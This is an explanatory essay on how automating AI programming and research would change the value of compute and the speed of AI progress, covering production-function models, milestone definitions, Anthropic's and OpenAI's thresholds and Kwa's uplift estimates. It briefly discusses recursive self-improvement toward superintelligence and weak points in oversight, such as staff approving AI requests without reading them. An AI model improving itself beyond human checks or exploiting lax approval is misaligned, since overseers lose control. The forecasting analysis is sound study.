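# Automated AI Research and Programming: What They Would Do to the Value of Compute and the Timing of Takeoff

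## What goes into making a better AI model?

In automated AI research, AI systems help produce better AI systems by writing code, deciding which experiments are worth running, and running them. AI companies already have their own models do much of the coding, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Forecasters treat the automation of programming and of research as milestones because each could change how fast AI improves and the best way for a company to use its computing power, or "compute".

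A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, which is a very large collection of numbers. A training program running on chips adjusts these numbers step by step until the network predicts text well and succeeds at practice tasks. People supply the network's design, the training procedure and the data.

Work on the recipe starts with an idea, such as a new way to filter the training data. Engineers write the code for it, and researchers train one small model with the change and one without it to see whether it helps. Staff at OpenAI then write tests of the model's performance, build the software for trying the idea at larger scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that worked into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the whole process.

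Results from small models don't always hold for larger ones. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas fail at small scale but work at large scale. Training on human ratings of a model's answers would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, yet it became very important for GPT-4. A company therefore retests promising ideas on larger models, which takes far more compute than the first tests. The ideas that still work go into one large final training run. The company then serves the resulting model to customers, running it on chips each time someone sends a request.

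### Four uses of compute

Final training compute goes into the run that produces a released model. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas before that run, including smaller and failed training runs. AI-worker compute runs the AI systems that write code and do research inside the company. Serving compute runs models for customers. The first three are development compute.

AI-worker compute is the newest input. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step programming tasks on their own. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) could find no data on how much of AI companies' research spending goes to AI-worker compute. They cite an estimate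 that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest.

Chips can be moved between uses fairly easily. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the number of chips assigned to one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Researchers put more chips to work on other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. Because a chip can do any of these jobs, the uses compete, and a change that makes one more productive can draw compute away from the rest.

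### Effective compute

A company can improve its models by training them with more compute or by finding a better recipe, which yields a more capable model from the same compute. Software efficiency is how much capability a recipe gets from a given amount of training compute. In practice, researchers fix a level of capability and measure how much less compute a new recipe needs to reach it.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose a company trains its next model with three times as many chips, for the same length of time, using a recipe that is three times as efficient. Effective compute is then nine times as large, and the new model should be about as capable as one trained on nine times the chips with the old recipe. Anthropic reasons the same way in a video it made for investors, which Willison (2026), a software developer, transcribed. If a model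 takes 100 units of compute to train, a fourfold "compute multiplier" lets the company train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would once have needed 400.

Training compute is the money spent multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy therefore writes effective compute as the product of software efficiency, the computation chips provide per dollar, and spending, so the growth rates of the three add up.

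"Software" covers data as well as algorithms, and data may be the larger part. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates recent software progress at around tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and says much of this probably comes from cleaner, better targeted and machine-written training data. The interval is wide enough that forecasts based on a single figure warrant caution.

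The multiplication also treats the recipe and the amount of compute as independent, but some improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. Part of what looks like progress in software may thus come from building larger models with ideas that are already several years old. Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, distorts the measure in another way. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it copied for 3 percent of the training compute, which counts as an enormous gain in efficiency, but the method only reproduces what a larger model can already do. Effective compute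 remains the usual measure in forecasting models because it combines progress in chips and ideas in a single number.

### Labour and experiments

Forecasting models generally attribute software efficiency to two inputs. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists them as cognitive labour, to design better algorithms, and compute, to run the experiments that test them. Humans or AI can supply the labour. The main question for automation is how much faster software improves when labour becomes abundant but experiment compute does not.

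Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs, the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model), gives this version for AI research:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The powers on labour and experiment compute sum to 1, so ten times as much of both makes progress ten times as fast. Ten times the labour with the same experiment compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). The powers are Greenblatt's guesses, and he finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. Ten times the labour would then make progress about 5 times as fast if labour had the larger power, or about twice as fast if compute did.

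Labour in this formula means the same staff working faster. A staff ten times larger would achieve less than the same people working at ten times the speed, because a larger staff would duplicate some work and some steps can't start until others finish. The formula gives the speed of progress only at one moment. It doesn't account for the fact that good ideas tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

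Faster software progress speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor, because some AI progress comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of it to algorithms and one third to training compute. With that split, if ten times the labour makes software progress 3.5 times faster and training compute grows as before, overall progress is about 2.7 times faster (two thirds of 3.5, plus one third). Forethought assumes an even split, which would lower the figure to about 2.3.

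Cobb-Douglas has a built-in assumption that matters a great deal here: enough labour can always make up for missing compute. Under it, progress can become as fast as one likes with no new chips at all. A more general formula, the constant-elasticity function, drops the assumption. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research. With E for experiment compute and L for labour, both set to 1 at today's level, it reads:

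speed of software progress = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so the scarcer one limits output.

When ρ = −1 and the weights are equal, the formula averages 1/E and 1/L and takes the reciprocal of the result. With ten times the labour and the same compute, the average of 1 and 0.1 is 0.55, so progress is 1.8 times as fast. Even unlimited labour would only lower the average to 0.5, so with compute fixed, progress could at most double. The table gives the speed of software progress for several values of ρ, with equal weights, experiment compute fixed and today's speed set to 1.

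| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

(Cobb-Douglas gives 3.2 here rather than 3.5 because the weights are equal.) For a tenfold rise in labour, it makes little difference whether ρ is 0 or −0.2, but for a thousandfold rise the same two values give 32 and about 10. Automation could well bring rises of that size. Forethought considers a scenario in which each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies labour by 900. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. Evidence on the elasticity in AI research is thin. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill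 and Wu, 2025) reports two conflicting estimates based on data from four AI companies.

### The feedback loop and takeoff

For most of AI's history, the labour in these formulas was human, and a company could get more of it only by hiring. When AI systems do the research, the supply of labour depends on how good they are and how many the company can run. This creates a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, the research raises software efficiency, and higher software efficiency makes better AI. Good (1965) stated the core of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, arguing that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines.

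Cunningham and colleagues show why using AI to build better AI does not have to lead to an "intelligence explosion", as I. J. Good thought it unquestionably would. Each round of this loop has to produce enough improvement to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and a shortage of any input that AI cannot supply, such as experiment compute or good data, can weaken the loop. If progress did keep accelerating with the stock of chips held fixed, forecasters would call it a software intelligence explosion. There is also a slower loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips.

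Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding people at nearly all mental work. Timelines concern how long it will take AI to reach the start of that period. Writers disagree about where the start lies, so forecasts that look comparable sometimes are not. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures it from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His median of about three years therefore covers a period that ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson's best guess for the step from there to superintelligence was less than a year.

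Automating programming and automating research are separate milestones because they affect progress in different ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). Skill at research is called research taste, which an automated researcher needs in addition to an automated coder's programming ability. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, automating coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but further gains in coding matter less and less as compute for experiments runs short. Better taste gets more out of every experiment, so it can keep speeding up progress even when the number of experiments cannot rise. The fastest takeoffs in the model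 usually come from improvements in taste alone.

The boundary between engineering and research taste is not sharp. Anthropic describes how its employees move, with experience, from fixing a button that does not work, to finding out why a network slows down under load, to deciding what a team should build next. The work requires judgement well before the last of these stages. Some forecasters treat engineering and taste as one skill. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, does this in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Because of this simplification, the model cannot represent AI whose taste is better than any human researcher's, so it can forecast when automation arrives but not how fast takeoff would go.

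## What counts as an automated coder or an automated researcher?

People use "automation of AI research" to mean anything from a helpful coding assistant to a company with no human researchers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the phrase to any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. AI companies already use AI this way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* uses a much stricter standard, which only AI that could handle the entire development cycle independently would meet, from framing research questions and designing experiments to building, testing and refining new systems. Forethought calls such systems ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation".

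Besides listing the tasks an AI must do, forecasters who want to put a date on a milestone have to decide how well, how fast and how cheaply it must do them. They have set different standards.

### Replacing the programmers

AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. To make this exact, the group imagines two versions of a present-day company. One keeps its human coders but gives them no AI, while the other has no human coders and spends 5 percent of its compute on running the AI. The AI is an automated coder if the second company moves at least as fast as the first.

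A company with such an AI would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It may still want both, because the engineers might catch mistakes the AI misses or do the few jobs it does badly, and the two together could achieve far more than either alone. The AI only has to match engineers working without AI, which is easier than matching engineers at these companies now that they use AI in their work.

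The superhuman coder is a much more demanding concept. It comes from AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025 by people who later built the AI Futures Project's model. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets two requirements. Using 5 percent of its compute, an AI company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 engineers would need 15,000 agents, each doing in a day what its best engineer does in a month. If the work divided perfectly, they would produce 900 times as much code as 500 copies of that engineer.

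Even companion documents differ on the details. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another part of AI 2027, counts 30 agents for every human *researcher*. Under this wording, the company with 500 engineers would need twice as many agents if it had 1,000 researchers in all.

The speed and cost requirements alone can delay the milestone considerably. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long it would take to get from AI that does the engineers' work at human speed and cost to AI that meets the 30-fold requirements, if AI progress continued at its 2024 rate. Lifland's median was 6.9 months, with an 80 percent interval from one month to four years. Jurkovic's median was 6 months, and professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated 13.5 months. AI Futures Project has since made the automated coder its main coding milestone, so its newer dates and those in AI 2027 are for different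 milestones.

### Replacing the researchers

An automated coder can leave the choice of experiments to people. A superhuman AI researcher can't, and here too the bar has moved while the name stayed the same. In AI 2027 the term means AI that does the job of the company's best researcher 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers. In its December 2025 model, AI Futures Project dropped the 30-fold requirements. The AI's research taste now has to equal that of an imagined staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the best one. The AI gets 1 percent of the company's compute for this, and must also qualify as an automated coder on 5 percent. (The allowance for coding is larger because companies currently put more human labour into coding than into choosing experiments.)

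Thomas Kwa's research note for METR measures the share of AI research work that AI can do, instead of comparing AI with staff. Kwa forecasts when that share will pass 99 percent, and treats the result as a forecast for both the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. If AI does a fraction f of the work in almost no time and people spend all their time on the rest, the same staff gets through 1/(1 − f) times as much, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This factor is the labour uplift, or how much AI multiplies the useful work of a company's researchers and engineers. Kwa assumes that f was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026, for an uplift of 1.33 to 2. At 75 percent the uplift is 4, at 99 percent it is 100, and at 99.9 percent it is 1,000.

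In Kwa's model, the automated share of work, f, never reaches 100 percent, and no task can substitute for another. These deliberately cautious assumptions oddly imply that a company with 99 percent automation would be better off losing its AI than its staff. Without staff, nobody would do the last 1 percent of the work and research would stop, whereas switching off the AI would slow research enormously but not stop it. Real AI systems would probably do the remaining tasks badly rather than not at all, but a high share of automated work still doesn't prove that AI could replace the staff.

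AI Futures Project defines three further stages:

- **Superintelligent AI researcher.** The AI is above the company's best researcher by twice the distance between the best researcher and the median one, measured in standard deviations. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9 above it.
- **Top-human-expert-dominating AI.** The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 percent of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI compute.
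- **Artificial superintelligence.** The AI could automate the same 95 percent of remote jobs and exceed the best human at them by twice the distance between the best human and the median professional. To make professions comparable, the group takes as its "median professional" the median person if everyone who had sat the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the job.

The last two concern all remote work, and AI Futures Project warns that its model translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly. A forecast for either depends on that translation as well as on the speed of AI research.

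### Beating people and doing without them

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, proposes a test based on dismissing people. Take the leading AI company and fire all its technical staff. If its technical progress, as measured by the relevant benchmarks, slows by less than 25 percent, AI research is fully automated. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she calls the 25 percent arbitrary and places it on a scale with three named points:

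- **Adequacy:** without people, AI makes some progress, however slow.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed progress up.

Farming shows why these points can be far apart. Cotra expects that modern agriculture would lose well over 90 percent of its output without its machines. Without people it would lose all of it, because tractors and combine harvesters don't run farms. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent because people and machines depend on each other. So agricultural machinery is enormously productive but hasn't reached adequacy. Chess is at the other extreme. A person paired with a strong chess program can compete only by deferring to it on every move, so the person adds nothing.

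The automated coder is defined by a parity test limited to programming. The test shows whether a company would keep its human programmers or its AI if it could keep only one, but it reveals little about whether the company would be better off with both. At parity, people are probably still better than AI at many important subtasks. Cotra describes her own 25 percent test as somewhat beyond parity.

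The superhuman AI researcher is harder to classify. AI Futures Project describes it as making all human researchers obsolete, which sounds like supremacy, but the formal definition still compares AI working alone with people working alone, assuming those people are all as good as the best human researcher. An AI could meet this definition while a few human researchers still contributed enough to justify their salaries.

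Cotra expects AI research to take a couple of years to get from adequacy to parity, and up to another year to reach supremacy. Two people who both agree with her forecast could therefore give dates about three years apart because they chose different points on the scale. She writes that if someone thinks powerful AI is only a few years away, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

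### Doubling the pace of progress

All these definitions concern what AI could do in place of people, or how much of their work it does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, also has a threshold for the effect on progress, whoever does the work. Anthropic will treat its threshold for AI research as met in either of two cases. In one, its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which the policy lays down two conditions:

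- (a) "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The comparison is with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
- (b) It is plausible that the faster pace is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" and not just to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity, so that still greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

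The words "expect" and "plausible" make Anthropic's threshold easier to meet than it first appears. Anthropic can declare it met before progress has doubled, without proving that AI was the cause, and even if it still needs every employee. A company could also pass the substitution test without any acceleration, by replacing its whole staff with AI that worked no faster than they did.

The bar is high in another respect. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If compute still only triples, software efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years' worth of software progress in one. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights on labour and experiment compute, making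 software progress three times as fast takes nine times the labour.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the same way and gets a labour uplift of roughly four to nine, before allowing for the way good ideas become harder to find. (She judged in November 2026 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.)

Doubling researchers' productivity would be a much smaller change. With the same weights, it would make software progress 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. The policy's earlier wording, about compressing two years of AI progress into one, could be read as referring to this doubling of productivity. Anthropic (2026) explains in its change log that it rewrote the passage in April to make clear that it means the pace of AI capabilities as a whole.

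OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement is an impact equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", with 2024 as the baseline (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). A company could reach this threshold well before its overall progress doubled.

### One company, many verdicts

Suppose AI does 75 percent of the research work at an AI company, so the labour uplift is 4. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, the company's software progress is twice as fast as its staff would manage without AI. Without the staff, the AI would carry on at 1.2 times the speed of the unaided staff. The company can run two coding agents per engineer on 5 percent of its compute, and each agent works as fast as the best engineer. The AI's research taste equals that of the median researcher. Training compute grows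 at its old pace and, as in Anthropic's example, normally accounts for half of overall progress.

| Test | The company's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI use that speeds up research | Software progress is 2 times as fast | Pass |
| ASARA | AI can run the whole research cycle alone | Pass |
| Adequacy | Progress continues without staff | Pass |
| Automated coder | AI alone outdoes the unaided engineers | Pass |
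| Parity | Software progress falls 50% without AI, 40% without staff | Pass |
| OpenAI's "High" level | Each researcher's work goes 4 times as far | Pass |
| Less than 25% slower without staff | 40% slower | Fail |
| Anthropic's full substitution | AI can't make up for the loss of the staff | Fail |
| Anthropic's doubling of progress | Overall progress is 1.5 times as fast | Fail |
| Superhuman coder | 2 agents per engineer at the best engineer's speed; needs 30 at 30 times that speed | Fail |
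| Superhuman AI researcher | Taste of the median researcher; needs the best | Fail |
| 99% automation | 75% | Fail |
| Supremacy | Staff still speed progress up | Fail |

Some of these verdicts depend on how one reads the definition. The company counts as ASARA only if the definition requires AI to complete the whole cycle but not to do every part as well as the best people. One could also argue that the AI substitutes for Anthropic's "entire set" of researchers, since it alone outpaces the staff working without AI. The table uses the stricter reading, which requires that the company could dismiss the staff without being set back.

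How far the company misses the 25 percent test depends on how progress is measured. Without staff, its software progress would slow by 40 percent. But benchmark scores also rise because of new chips, which the company would still have. With both sources counted, the slowdown is 27 percent, just over the limit. The company is further from passing Anthropic's test, which requires its effective compute to grow 81-fold a year. It now grows 27-fold (3 times the compute and 9 times the software efficiency).

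A forecaster who waits for an automated coder would say that the milestone has arrived, while one who waits for 99 percent automation could have years to go. In METR's note, Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. He also assumes that moving from 50 to 73 percent automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. At 13-fold growth a year, moving from 75 to 99 percent would take about two to six years, or less if automation sped up progress along the way, as Kwa's model predicts.

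Companies needn't pass the tests in the order the table lists them. At another hypothetical company, AI makes the staff ten times as productive but gets hopelessly stuck without them. With the same weights, the company's overall progress would be slightly more than twice as fast as before. It would meet Anthropic's conditions for dramatic acceleration but fail even the test of adequacy.

### How an outsider could tell

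No company is likely to fire its researchers to test whether AI can do the work without them. Cotra thinks adequacy in particular could pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to AI that was barely capable of it. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements that could supply indirect evidence. The closest to a direct test is an experiment that gives the same research tasks to AI alone, to people alone and to people working with AI. If AI alone beat people alone, that would be evidence of parity on those tasks. If people working with AI did no better than AI alone, AI would be approaching supremacy. However, the tasks in such experiments tend to be shorter and better defined than real research, and the choice of tasks can favour either AI or people.

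Other measurements come from a company's ordinary operations. One is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for research and development / total research and development spending × 100

As AI takes over work that people did, spending should shift from salaries to compute. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on staff, so its capital share is 67 percent. If it adds $1 billion of compute for AI workers, the share rises to 75 percent. But the share would rise just as much if the company spent the extra billion on a larger training run, which needn't involve any automation. Higher chip prices would also raise it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the capital share together with a breakdown of how the company uses its compute. Growth in the compute used to run AI inside the company, especially relative to the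 compute that serves customers, is better evidence of automation than growth in total compute.

How researchers spend their time could help distinguish automated coding from automated research. Chan and colleagues propose software that sorts what is on researchers' screens by activity, such as writing and debugging code, designing experiments, interpreting results, directing AI and checking its output. A steep fall in the hours spent writing and debugging code would suggest that AI had taken over the programming. If the hours spent forming hypotheses and interpreting results also fell, AI would probably be taking over research too. The software would not record thinking done away from the screen, and hours can also shift because a company changes its priorities. Staff may also object to the monitoring.

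A list of what AI is allowed to do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run, would show how far a company trusts its AI with research. But the list could mislead, because people may approve other requests without reading them closely. The number of researchers is an even less reliable guide. It should eventually fall if AI replaces them, but until then AI may make each researcher more valuable, so a company close to full automation could still be hiring.

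Outsiders can see little of this. They can estimate how many researchers a company has from sites such as LinkedIn, and roughly how it divides its compute from what it spends. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they use for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Most other figures exist only inside the companies, if anyone collects them, and a company that feared government intervention might understate how much it had automated. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that independent organisations check what companies report.

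Anthropic's threshold poses a different problem, because condition (b) is about the cause of faster progress, and the benchmark results that outsiders can follow show only its pace. Anthropic has found such judgements hard even with full access to its own data. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not met an earlier version of the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

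Most of these measurements also detect automation only after it has happened, and they could miss the most important step. Chan and colleagues note that AI might do nearly all of a company's research while progress was still limited by one human activity, such as setting the overall direction. Automating that activity could speed up research dramatically but barely change the measurements. In Kwa's formula, going from 99 to 99.9 percent automation adds less than one percentage point to the share of work AI does but multiplies the labour uplift by ten.

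## How much would research speed up if AI did all the programming?

If AI wrote all of a company's code instantly and for free, researchers would still have to read, talk to colleagues, plan experiments and interpret the results. A researcher who now spends half the week on this work and the other half programming would double their output. It couldn't rise further unless extra code could replace some of the other work.

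Amdahl's law also applies here, with coding as the automated part. The maximum speedup depends heavily on β, the share of working time spent coding, which nobody has measured well. Kwa uses 50 percent because it is roughly the median of what the people he asks find reasonable.

The assumption that code can't replace other work is too strict. When code takes little effort to produce, a researcher can test an idea instead of arguing about it, or try five variants instead of thinking hard about which one to build. The elasticity of substitution can measure how easily coding replaces other work, just as it does for labour and experiment compute. At an elasticity of 0, coding and other work are needed in fixed proportions and the limit of 2 holds. With β at one half, the limit rises to 4 at an elasticity of 0.5 and to about 10 at 0.7, and there is no limit at an elasticity of 1.

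### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day into the company's codebase as in 2024. In July, Kwa worked out what this implied for labour uplift. The increase can't be explained if research requires code and other work in fixed proportions, because a researcher who does twice as much research would then need only twice as much code and have no use for eight times as much. Either researchers are using code in place of other work, or much of the new code is worth little.

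Kwa starts with the Cobb-Douglas formula and assumes that AI helps with nothing except coding:

labour uplift = (increase in code)^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Under this formula, people keep splitting their time equally between coding and other work, no matter how fast coding becomes. They write eight times as much code in the same hours and do as much other work as before, so their combined output is 2.83 times as large.

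He then uses the constant-elasticity function, which lets people move their time. Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity between coding and other work, and g is how many times faster an hour of coding has become:

labour uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Anthropic hasn't published g. But for each value of σ, only one value of g would lead researchers who divide their time sensibly to write exactly eight times as much code. Kwa solves for it and gets these results:

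| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will have moved most of their time out of coding, so each hour of coding must have become enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good replacement, they will have moved into coding, and a modest speed-up per hour is enough. Poorer replacement therefore implies a larger coding speed-up, but it also means that a given speed-up helps research less, and the two effects nearly cancel. This is partly luck, because they cancel best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold (e²),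 and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that.

The table also helps narrow down σ. Kwa thinks it reasonable to believe that coding output per hour has risen by a factor of less than 23 and that Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17 percent of their time coding. If so, σ is at least 0.5.

These calculations treat all code alike, but AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script for a quick plot, much more than code that a large training run depends on. Kwa divides code into these two kinds, which can't easily replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of that on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, low-stakes code must now be about 23 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The labour uplift is then 2.49. It would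 be 2.33 if low-stakes code used to take 90 percent of coding time, and 2.66 if it took 30 percent. Kwa rejects shares outside that range. A share of 10 percent, for example, would mean that low-stakes coding had become about 139 times as fast.

### How much of the code is worth having?

All of these results assume that a line of code in 2026 is as useful as a line of the same kind in 2024. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 trial by METR, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Dividing by the central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

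Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, the amount of code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It reached 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. A switch from terse human code to wordy AI code can't explain most of that later rise.

Engineers may also be using AI to write code that is barely worth writing. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built a web page for viewing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. People call these "Cadillac tasks", luxuries that wouldn't have been worth the time before AI. The constant-elasticity function already allows for some of this, because it gives each extra line of code less value than the last. Kwa also argues that such code can't be worthless if people choose their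 work sensibly. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast at a task, and they now think it worth doing, the result must be at least a twenty-fifth as valuable as the code they would otherwise have written by hand. But people don't always choose sensibly, and they may take on some of these tasks because coding with AI is fun.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of what remains has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code, which the Cobb-Douglas formula would convert to an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks an uplift below 2 would require very large effects from verbosity, useless code or badly spent time. Rush's numbers don't look extreme on the public evidence, so the eightfold figure alone isn't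 enough to show a twofold uplift. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how much of its code does anything useful.

The calculation could also be too low, because it assumes AI helps only with code. If AI made the other half of the work just 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Software progress also depends on inputs other than labour, so we have to convert the labour uplift into a speedup in software progress as a second step. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour and no change in experiment compute, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes software progress 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take a labour uplift of about 3.5.

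Kwa uses an uplift of 3.5 as the point at which Anthropic would reach its threshold of doubled progress. That seems too low, because the threshold covers all progress in AI capabilities, while Greenblatt's formula covers only algorithmic progress. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also includes the third of progress that he attributes to larger training runs, and calculates that doubling the total would require an uplift of about 5.3. His understanding is that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8.

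The table combines the two conversions to estimate the speedup at a company whose AI does all the programming. It assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time and now takes none, that AI helps with nothing else, and that compute grows as before. It uses Kwa's formula for the labour uplift and Greenblatt's weights for the rest.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Labour uplift | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall AI progress |
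|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Free programming would almost double the pace of AI progress if the elasticity is 0.5, the lowest value Kwa finds believable, and well over double it if the elasticity is 0.7. Kwa's estimate of today's uplift barely depends on the elasticity, but forecasts of the effect of fully automating coding depend on it more than on almost anything else.

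In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guesses that, as of spring 2026, AI had made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Part of the gap exists because engineering is only part of research labour.

Kwa doesn't find such small multipliers reassuring, because compute is growing too. If research compute rose eightfold over two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, research would go about 5.1 times as fast, with AI labour contributing only a factor of two. In July he thought labour uplift could reach 3.5 within a year or so. Only four months later, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had passed its threshold, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

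### Faster workers and more workers

Both conversions use what Greenblatt calls serial labour uplift. A serial uplift of 4 means that a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have everyone work four times as fast, including when thinking and in meetings. A parallel uplift of 4 means that the company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have four times as many staff, with the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company.

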